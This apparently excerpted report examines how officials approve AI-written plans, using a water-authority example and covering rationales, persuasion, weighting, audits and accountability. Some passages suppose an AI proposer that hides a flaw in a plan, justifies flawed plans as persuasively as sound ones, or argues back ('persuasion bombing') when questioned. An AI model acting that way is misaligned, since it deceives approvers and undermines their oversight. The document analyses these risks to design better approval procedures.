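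In all three versions, then, adding rationales did not improve on advice alone. The latest version shows that evaluators with rationales did not do detectably better than those with no AI help, but not that they did worse.

Charles Ayoubi, one of the researchers, reports in ESSEC Knowledge's *The Human-AI Oversight Paradox* that when the model wrongly recommended rejecting a good proposal, evaluators who saw only the advice overruled it 80% of the time, compared with 40% for those who also saw a rationale. This gap is much larger than any in the table. However, it can be based on only some of the 28 proposals that the model rejected, so a few unusually convincing rationales could have strongly affected it.

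Another limit is that the study measured accuracy against expert opinion, not the startups' later success. The model's strictness was also partly the researchers' choice, because they made it reject any proposal it scored below 75% on any criterion. They set that threshold to fit the organizers' aim of rejecting more than half of the submissions, and they call it somewhat arbitrary. A lower threshold would have produced fewer rejections for the rationales to justify.

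### Self-protection, persuasion or less work?

The results seem consistent with approvers wanting a decision they can defend. De Freitas and colleagues interpret them partly this way, writing that confident rationales give evaluators "ready-made justifications" for dismissing ideas. Rejection is also safer for evaluators, because a startup that never gets funding can't embarrass them by failing later.

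But the researchers did not vary whether evaluators had to answer for their decisions, so the experiment can't show that self-protection was the cause. The evaluators may instead have come to agree with the model's advice. The advice also had broadly similar effects on people connected with MIT Solve and on the students, although the first group presumably had more reason to care what the organization thought of them.

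Persuasion could explain several of the findings. Lane and colleagues (2025) found that evaluators agreed with the model more when its rationales were persuasive and consistent across the criteria. The rationales had the clearest effect on questions of judgment, where an evaluator can't refute a claim by looking up a fact. However, the researchers did not randomly assign more and less persuasive rationales, and the proposals with the most persuasive rationales may also have had the most obvious faults.

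The third explanation is that evaluators read the rationales instead of the proposal. As De Freitas and colleagues describe the latest version, evaluators who saw rationales engaged less with the proposals and were less likely to overrule the model even when they should have. They did not finish faster, which suggests that they spent time on the rationales that they would otherwise have spent on the proposal. Each of the five criteria had a rationale of around 200 words. At 250 words a minute, reading all five would take about four minutes, longer than the timer allowed for the whole decision.

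Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes a reading task that supports this account. Participants could check an AI system's answer by doing the task themselves or by studying the system's explanation, which was equally hard. They tended to accept the answer without doing either. The article suggests that people are more likely to engage with an explanation when it is simpler than the task.

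Persuasion and saved effort together explain the results well enough that we don't need to assume anyone feared blame. Self-protection may still matter in real approvals, where people have jobs to lose. But an official could also approve the more defensible plan sincerely, after reading little besides the argument for it.

The experiment also differs from the water authority's problem because people wrote the proposals and the AI system only judged them. It therefore applies most directly to an AI evaluator that recommends rejecting Plan A. If the evaluator writes that the authority "has not shown that the public would accept a shutdown," the official may find the sentence hard to answer and useful to quote.

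### Persuasive wording and plain explanations

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) did vary the persuasiveness of explanations at random. Its 320 participants judged whether students had passed a class or whether people earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right roughly 70% of the time. Some saw only the prediction, while others also saw a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation.

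People followed the predictions more often when they came with an explanation, but the explanations had no significant effect on accuracy because the increase was about the same for wrong predictions as for right ones. The increase was clearest for neutral explanations and seemed to fade for extremely persuasive ones, perhaps because people found the exaggerated language unconvincing.

About 30% of people who saw only the prediction were more accurate than the model, as were 31% of those given a neutral explanation. The figures for the two persuasive explanations were 23% and 24%, but these differences could be due to chance. Participants learned the right answer after every judgment, an advantage the official at the water authority doesn't have.

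Approvers may therefore agree more often with a calm explanation than with an emphatic one. This makes the problem harder to notice, because an approver who watches for exaggeration will find none.

Wording can still affect choices when the facts stay the same. In *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026), 529 people across two experiments chose among products, some of which had a verified environmental advantage. Stating the advantage plainly did not affect their choices. Describing its good consequences, or saying that other people valued it, roughly doubled the odds that they chose a sustainable product, which would raise a 50% chance to 67%.

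Those descriptions also made the choice feel easier, as the theory of reason-based choice would predict if the descriptions gave people a reason that the bare fact did not. But the participants were shoppers who didn't have to justify their choices to anyone, so this is evidence that a rationale can settle a choice, but it doesn't show whether having one protects the chooser from criticism.

Explanations sometimes improve decisions. *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (SmarterArticles, 2026) argues that they help or hurt depending on whether the reader can check them. It discusses experiments by Ruth Cohen and colleagues in which people caught 16.2% of an AI system's mistakes when it explained its answers and 37.5% when it gave the probability that it was right. The researchers first presented this as evidence of a "persuasion paradox," but later revised their paper to report that the differences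 among the four kinds of support narrowly missed statistical significance. They concluded that no single kind works best everywhere.

*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports that fairness explanations made parole decisions fairer. The researchers simulated both the AI recommendations and the explanations to control how biased the recommendations were. They acknowledge that this makes the results harder to generalize to real AI systems, particularly because it is unclear how persuasive those systems would be.

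DHInsights (2026) appears to describe the same skin-cancer research that Zewe reported, and says that adding explanations to an AI recommendation might do more harm than good in some situations. The research included both physicians and laypeople, and its comparisons included explanations written by language models and predictions with no explanation.

None of these experiments measured whether a rationale makes a decision easier to defend afterward. The heavier penalties for loan officers who avoided explanations are indirect evidence that it does, but they may only show that people dislike willful ignorance. An official who reads a rationale, believes it and turns out to be wrong could still get much of the blame.

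### Proposers that learn what approvers like

A proposer's rationales can become more convincing than its plans deserve even if it doesn't intend to mislead anyone. Suppose approvers' ratings depend equally on a plan's quality and on how polished its rationale is, and the two are unrelated. An AI system drafts 20 plans and submits the one it expects approvers to rate highest. If it predicts the ratings perfectly, the submitted plan's quality and its rationale's polish will each be, on average, about 1.3 standard deviations above those of a typical draft.

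Choosing by quality alone would have produced a plan about 1.9 standard deviations better than a typical draft. In this example, selecting for approval also improves the plan, but by less than its rating suggests. If approvers can't judge quality at all, selection improves only the plan's polish.

AI systems can learn to predict what approvers like. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026), 6,749 scientists rated research ideas that language models had derived from the scientists' own papers. They favored ideas that resembled their own, and cared more about whether an idea was probably true than whether it was new. The researchers then trained a fairly small model on these ratings, and it predicted the scientists' taste up to 27% better than leading models did.

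They built this model to evaluate ideas, but a proposer could use a similar one to decide which ideas to submit, which would benefit familiar plans most. De Freitas and colleagues note that training on human ratings can have the same effect on language models in general, because a model learns to give typical answers if raters prefer conventional ones.

Grant applications may already show something like this. Dolan (2026), in *Scientists who use AI propose less distinctive ideas for federal research grants*, describes a study in which scientists who used generative AI tended to propose topics closer to recently funded ones. At the US National Institutes of Health, applications with heavy AI use won funding more often, and the resulting papers were modestly more routine. Scientists who use AI may differ from others in ways that affect both their funding and their papers, and a routine paper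 can be more useful than a novel one. Still, the pattern is consistent with AI making applications easier to approve without making the research more original.

An AI system that proposes a plan can also defend it when someone questions it. Harvard's D^3 Institute summarizes research on "persuasion bombing," in which professionals tried to check AI systems' answers and the systems pushed back and tried to persuade them. An official who asks an AI system whether the 2% estimate is too low may therefore get a more persuasive argument for 2% without getting a better estimate.

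All of this makes it plausible that AI proposers will supply convincing rationales, but it does not show that training for approval makes a system more convincing without also making it more correct. To test that, researchers would have to compare the same system before and after such training, measuring how often its plans are good and how often people approve the bad ones.

### What a direct test would require

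None of these experiments randomly assigned accountability to approvers choosing among several AI plans. The claim that accountability pushes approvers toward the plan that is easiest to defend is therefore an inference from separate findings about accountability and about AI rationales. It is plausible, but accountability could instead make approvers check a rationale they would otherwise accept.

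Researchers could test this directly by giving water officials the figures for Plans A and B, with an equally polished rationale for each. Half the officials would decide anonymously, and half would expect to explain their decision to a board after the results came in. The researchers would also ask all the officials, in confidence and with a reward for accuracy, which plan had the higher expected value for the authority.

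If accountable officials were more likely than other officials to say Plan A was better and then approve Plan B, they would be protecting themselves. If they were more likely to say Plan B was better, accountability would have changed their beliefs. Giving some officials a rationale for only one of the plans would show whether the rationale increased either effect.

*Do AI-Generated Assessments Affect Social Impact Scoring by Human Evaluators?* (Banal-Estañol, 2026) is a registered trial that will answer part of this question. The plan is to give evaluators either impartial evidence from an AI system, the same evidence in the form of persuasive arguments, or no AI assessment. This should separate the effect of the evidence from that of the persuasion, but the trial does not vary accountability.

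### The case for preferring defensible plans

The preference for defensible plans, described so far as a drawback, may be a benefit if better-argued plans are usually better. There is some reason to think that AI systems give good arguments. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) reports that former journal editors usually preferred AI-written reviews of unpublished papers to reviews by well-paid human experts. If the same is true of maintenance plans, an official who follows the better-argued recommendation will often do well.

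This evidence is limited because the editors were also approvers. They knew far more about research than most officials know about pumps, but their preference shows only that the reviews impressed them, and some of the criticisms could still have been wrong.

Approvers who trust their own judgment can do worse than those who defer. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* cites a 2018 study of 15 service companies that used job tests, in which managers who made more exceptions to the tests' recommendations tended to make worse hires. Himmelreich (2026) argues in *Humans Out of the Loop* that people mistake difficult cases for easy ones, and so ignore AI advice when it would help them most. On this view, a rationale is useful if it persuades people to follow good advice.

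How much it helps approvers to feel free to reject advice depends on how good the advice is. If a recommendation is right 95% of the time and an approver's own judgment is right 80% of the time, the approver should usually defer unless they have found a specific error. At MIT Solve, by contrast, evaluators did best when they had the advice and felt free to reject it.

Residents who lose their water in a shutdown are entitled to know why the authority took the risk. If the official can say only that an AI system gave Plan A a higher score, residents have nothing to examine or dispute, and the authority can't show that it would treat another district the same way. A plan with somewhat worse results may be the better choice if it rests on reasons people can contest, because the public may want a say in the decision as well as good results.

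This supports giving reasons that the public can examine, but not choosing whichever plan sounds best. "Plan A earns 2 million more on average after we count the cost of a shutdown" is also a reason the public can examine. If residents would accept it once they understood it, the official should explain it rather than approve Plan B to avoid the conversation.

The case for preferring defensible plans is strongest when the proposer may be untrustworthy. Suppose the AI system can't explain why Plan A is safe and may have hidden a flaw that makes a shutdown certain. A flawed Plan A would cost the authority 41 million, while a sound one would gain it 8 million on average and Plan B would gain it 6 million. The official should refuse the unexplained plan if the chance of such a flaw is above about 4%. If the chance is only 1%, refusing it gives up 1.5 million on average.

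Refusing unexplained plans protects the authority only if flawed plans are harder to justify than sound ones. Suppose 90 of every 100 plans are sound and 10 are flawed. If the official can find an adequate justification for 80% of the sound plans but only 20% of the flawed ones, they will approve 72 sound plans and two flawed ones. The share of approved plans that are flawed falls from 10% to under 3%.

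If the AI system has learned to justify flawed plans just as well, the official will approve eight of them along with the 72 sound ones. The authority then loses 18 sound plans without lowering the share of flawed plans approved, which is still 10%. Requiring reasons is therefore a safeguard only when approvers can check enough of them to tell a sound plan from a flawed one.

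## Which approval procedures make the better plan easier to choose?

A board can change how its official compares plans, records the decision and answers for it. Researchers have tested a few such measures on people using AI advice: having them judge a case before seeing the advice, changing their incentives, and letting an evaluator see how often they follow the AI. The case for the other measures extrapolates from experiments on choice and accountability or from government practice. None of this research involved officials approving plans written by an AI system.

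### Setting the weights before seeing the plans

Fixing the weights first is meant to counter the prominence effect, which can make safety count for more in a choice than the official thinks it should. It also stops the official from adjusting the weights to suit a plan they already like.

The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), written for British civil servants, describes a common method that adds up weighted scores, as in the value-based account. Each plan gets a score from 0 to 100 on each criterion, and the weights add up to 1.

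The guide warns against weighting criteria by how important they sound, because safety may then get a very high weight even if the plans hardly differ on it. It recommends swing weighting, in which people compare the value of moving from the worst level to the best on each criterion.

Suppose the official decides in advance that plans could bring between 0 and 10 million and carry a shutdown risk between 10% and 0%. Going from the lowest benefit to the highest is worth 10 million, and going from the highest risk to the lowest is worth 5 million because it removes a 10% chance of losing 50 million. Benefit therefore gets a weight of two-thirds and safety one-third. Plan A scores 90 on benefit and 80 on safety, while Plan B scores 60 and 100.

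| How the official sets the weights | Weight on safety | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swing weighting | 33% | 86.7 | 73.3 |
| Equal weights | 50% | 85.0 | 80.0 |
| "Safety matters twice as much" | 67% | 83.3 | 86.7 |

Plan B scores higher only if safety's weight is above 60%, which again means treating a shutdown as a loss of more than 150 million. *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, a British government supplement, recommends this kind of check on how robust the result is.

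The weights are valid only for the ranges used to set them. If plans differed by at most 3 million in benefit and two percentage points in risk, the swings would be worth 3 million and 1 million, and safety's weight would fall to 25%.

The method adds little when every criterion has a price, as here, because it reproduces the comparison of expected values. It is more useful when the official has to judge how bad it would be to cut off a hospital. When public money is involved, British policy limits the method to drawing up a long list of options and requires a cost-benefit or cost-effectiveness analysis for the short list.

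The guide also suggests looking for plans that are worse than another plan on every criterion. Removing them would eliminate decoys such as Plan C, provided the criteria cover everything that matters, including cost.

The best evidence for fixing the weights before choosing comes from the ski-trip experiments, in which students who knew a company's values did not give too much weight to the most important attribute when they chose. This evidence is limited because the students did not set the weights themselves.

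Fixed weights can also lock in a mistake. A plan may raise an issue nobody thought of, or the cost of a shutdown may depend on how full the reservoir is. The guide treats "it depends" as a sign that simple addition may not work. A proposer that knows the weights could also write plans that score well and do badly on whatever the criteria leave out. The official should therefore be able to change the weights, but should record any change and apply it to every plan.

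### Making the current schedule compete

Nobody has to defend the current schedule if the official can keep it by doing nothing. Listing it among the plans and requiring a signature to keep it is meant to counter status quo bias, omission bias and needless delay.

The current schedule has been valued at 0 so far only because the other plans are measured against it. Suppose the authority expects it to cost 30 million over four years in leaks, repairs and shutdowns, and that Plan A would reduce this to 22 million and Plan B to 24 million. A form that lists "30 million" beside the current schedule gives a very different impression from one that lists "0." The form should also state the cost of delay, which for Plan A was about 170,000 a month.

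This remedy is an extrapolation, and the evidence is mixed on whether people still favor the status quo when every option requires an action.

Listing the current schedule could make it a decoy that favors Plan B. If the schedule has a 1% risk of a shutdown, Plan B beats it on both benefit and safety, while Plan A beats it only on benefit. Listing the harm from delay might also rush an official who has a good reason to wait for an inspection, so the form should include the value of any information still to come.

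### Judging the plans before reading the AI's argument

Recording a judgment before seeing the AI's rationale should help approvers notice when the rationale is changing their minds, as rationales apparently did at MIT Solve. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, reports that a British parliamentary committee wants reviewers to be independent enough to form a view that isn't simply a product of the system's output.

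The experiments give this measure only modest support. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Some saw the AI system's findings immediately, and others first recorded a provisional diagnosis. Those who recorded a diagnosis first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. They rarely revised their diagnoses, and when they disagreed with the AI, they were less likely to want a colleague's opinion. However, they didn't take noticeably longer.

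Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, randomly assigned 70 doctors to consult an AI system before or after making their own diagnosis. Those who consulted it first scored 85% and the others 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who consulted it first scored 8.9 percentage points higher. Transcripts also suggested that the system did not analyze cases independently once it had a doctor's answers. An approver who records a judgment first should therefore keep it from the AI system too.

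Judging a case before seeing the AI's answer does not reliably protect people from a bad system. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes a study of 48 physicians who classified heart sounds with an AI system that became steadily less reliable. In the final block, when the system was always wrong, physicians who judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. However, *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) cites a large 2019 study by Green and Chen in which judging first improved performance, though Fogliato and colleagues call the gains marginal.

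In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a person and an AI system judge each case independently, and when they disagree, a second person decides. This procedure was more accurate than giving people AI advice, even with explanations, except when people alone did no better than chance.

Suppose each person is right 80% of the time, the AI is right 90% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. The first person and the AI are both right in 72% of cases and disagree in 26%. A second person settles 80% of those disagreements correctly, which adds 21 percentage points, for a total of 93%. If people are right only half the time, the total is 70%, which is 20 points lower than using the AI alone.

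These tasks had right answers or expert scoring, whereas approving a plan depends partly on value judgments. An official who has committed to Plan B may also start defending it, as people did in the accountability experiments after stating an opinion. Instead of a choice, officials could record estimates, such as the chance of a shutdown and how bad an interruption would be. This might reduce the risk, but researchers would still need to test it.

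### Writing down the reasons and the risks

A record made at the time of the decision should help reviewers judge the official by what the official knew. For Plan A, it would include the 2% estimate, the evidence for it, the 50 million cost, the expected value of each alternative and anything the official had not checked. If a shutdown followed, the record would show that the official had considered the risk.

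American courts already judge federal agencies on the reasons they gave when they acted. But Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, argues that this encourages agencies to write records that will survive court review instead of making better decisions. In one case, changing one number in an air-quality standard took three years, 700,000 public comments and a 200-page explanation.

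A record probably won't eliminate outcome bias, which appeared in the bypass experiment even though participants knew the risk. Reviewers might be less biased if they rated the record before learning the outcome, but this too is an extrapolation.

For the highest-stakes decisions, Caputo proposes that officials give written reasons instead of just accepting or rejecting the AI's recommendation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends documenting reasons for agreement as well as disagreement. If officials have to write reasons only when they overrule the AI, they can save work by agreeing with it.

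Requiring officials to write reasons may push them toward the plan that is easier to justify in writing. Plan B's safety takes one line to state, while the case for Plan A needs a calculation. It may also strengthen irrelevant reasons, such as those a decoy provides. An official could also copy the AI's rationale, in which case the record would show only how well the AI writes.

A better form would have the same questions for every plan, including what the authority gives up by choosing it. An official who approves Plan B would have to write "2 million on average" and explain why avoiding the risk is worth that much. The official should also state in their own words which claim they checked and how. This would make it harder to substitute a good sentence for a comparison, though it would not help with considerations that are hard to put into words.

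### Judging many decisions together

Holding officials to account for results as well as process should discourage empty paperwork. The hybrid system in the forecasting tournament used both kinds of accountability, with some success. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) tests the idea more directly with AI advice. Changing people's incentives reduced their overreliance on the advice and improved the joint performance of people and AI.

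Judging officials by results is fairer over many decisions than over one, but even many decisions may be too few. Suppose one official always approves plans like Plan A, another always approves plans like Plan B, and shutdowns are independent. The table shows how often the first official ends up with the worse total.

| Plans approved by each official | Shutdowns that would put the Plan A official behind | Chance of that happening |
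|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 1 | 18% |
| 20 | 2 | 6% |
| 50 | 4 | 2% |
| 100 | 7 | 0.4% |

The better official fares worse when judged on ten decisions together than on one. Ten approvals make a shutdown much more likely, and their combined extra benefit of 30 million is less than the 50 million lost in one shutdown. It takes 17 approvals for the extra benefit to outweigh one shutdown, which means 17 years for an official who approves one plan a year. A small authority would have to pool its results with those of other authorities, or score the estimates it can check sooner.

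Pooling also works less well if the same AI system wrote all the plans. If the system underestimates every risk, the failures will happen together. The board would at least discover the problem sooner, and it should then examine the system as well as the officials who relied on it.

### Several approvers who must answer one another

A second approver can challenge an argument that the first accepted, and research on group argument suggests that this helps most when the disputed point can be checked. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) gives the example of an AI system that evaluates job applicants. One set of overseers can ignore the system's evaluation of an applicant, a second looks for wider problems, and a third checks compliance. The second and third sets can stop the system, and all three report to one another.

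Adding approvers can weaken scrutiny if each assumes that the others are checking. If one careful official catches 60% of serious errors, three who work independently and equally carefully will miss only 6%. But if each relies on the others and catches only 20%, the three together will miss 51%, compared with 40% for the one careful official. Requiring everyone to agree can also block sound plans. If each of three approvers independently has a 20% chance of blocking a sound plan, at least one will block it 49% of the time, and the current schedule will continue.

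Giving each approver a named task would probably help. One could sign for the 2% estimate and another for the expected benefit, and each would have to answer the other's written objections. Someone should still be responsible for the whole decision, because a plan can be unsound even when each part looks sound. Evidence on shifting blame and on group reasoning makes these suggestions plausible, but it does not come from tests on people approving plans.

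In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue that the person who deploys an AI agent and the company that supplies it can each owe a full explanation for the same harm, because responsibility is not a fixed amount that must be divided among the people who share it. They do not discuss committees, but a board could adopt the same rule by making every approver answer for the whole decision.

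### Auditing how fast and how often officials agree

Caputo also proposes random audits of how officials respond to AI recommendations. An official who approves a forty-page plan in two minutes can't have read it, and one who never overrules the system may not be reviewing it. Data Protection Report (2019) had already described similar advice from the British data regulator, that organizations should flag reviewers who routinely agree with an AI system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output.

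A high rate of agreement is weak evidence of poor oversight on its own. If an AI system is right 95% of the time, it has a 36% chance of making no mistakes in 20 recommendations, and a perfect reviewer would then agree with all 20. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) therefore recommends comparing the override rate with the system's measured error rate. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) adds that frequent corrections don't prove good oversight, and recommends reviewing individual cases as well.

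There is direct evidence that auditing how often people follow recommendations can backfire. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 online workers to categorize images with AI recommendations. An evaluator's ratings helped decide who would be invited back at double the pay. The evaluator saw only accuracy for some workers, and for others also saw how often they had changed an answer to match the AI.

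Workers whose reliance on the AI was visible to the evaluator switched to its answer in 26.2% of cases, compared with 30.5% for workers whose reliance was hidden. They were also less accurate, at 76.4% compared with 79.1%. They knew that the evaluator had been told to judge only expected accuracy. Learning that the evaluator had also been assured of their good track record made no difference.

Their worry was reasonable, since returning workers whom Almog put in the evaluator's role penalized three extra uses of the AI's advice slightly more than one wrong answer. An official whose board audits how often they accept recommendations might likewise sometimes reject a good plan to look independent.

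Planting known errors avoids some of this problem because it measures whether reviewers catch mistakes, not how often they disagree. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends tracking the share of planted errors that reviewers catch. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), outside testers have planted failures to test the AI monitors of leading AI companies, but nobody has publicly reported a comparable test of the human reviewers behind those monitors. At the water authority, the auditor would have to reveal a planted error as soon as the official decided, before anyone acted on the plan. Officials might also learn to look for the kinds of errors auditors plant and miss others.

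An audit is unfair to an official who never had time to review the plans properly. ICO's *Human review*, guidance from the same British regulator, recommends that reviewers have a manageable caseload, training and independence. If an audit finds that an official approved plans in two minutes each, the board should check how many the official had to review that day before assigning blame.

### Owing an explanation without deserving blame

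Baum and colleagues distinguish answerability from blame. A person who is answerable must explain and justify what happened, even if they did nothing wrong. Blame is appropriate only if they can neither justify nor excuse it. A person justifies a decision by showing that it was right, and excuses it by admitting a fault but explaining why it would be unfair to blame them.

After a shutdown under Plan A, the official would always owe the board an explanation. If the 2% estimate was sound and the official compared the plans properly, the decision was justified. If the estimate was wrong because a contractor hid a crack that no reasonable check would have found, the official has an excuse. If the official ignored an engineer's warning about the crack, the official may deserve blame.

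This distinction is meant to reduce defensive decisions without letting officials avoid questions. In the earlier model, the official switched to Plan B if the personal penalty for a shutdown was more than 10 units. Suppose the penalty is 20 units, but the board imposes it only when it rejects the official's explanation. If the official thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the board will reject a sound explanation, the expected penalty for a shutdown is 5 units, and the official approves Plan A. If the chance is above one in two, the expected penalty is more than 10 units, and the official is again better off with Plan B.

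Baum and colleagues make a philosophical argument about people who set rules for AI agents in advance; they did not run an experiment on approvers. They also warn that documented rules and regular inspections can become "oversight theatre," which looks like control without providing any. A board could make the same mistake by excusing anyone who writes a good explanation. If it said that it separates answerability from blame but then dismissed the first official whose sound decision ended in a shutdown, other officials would probably pay more attention to the dismissal than to the policy.
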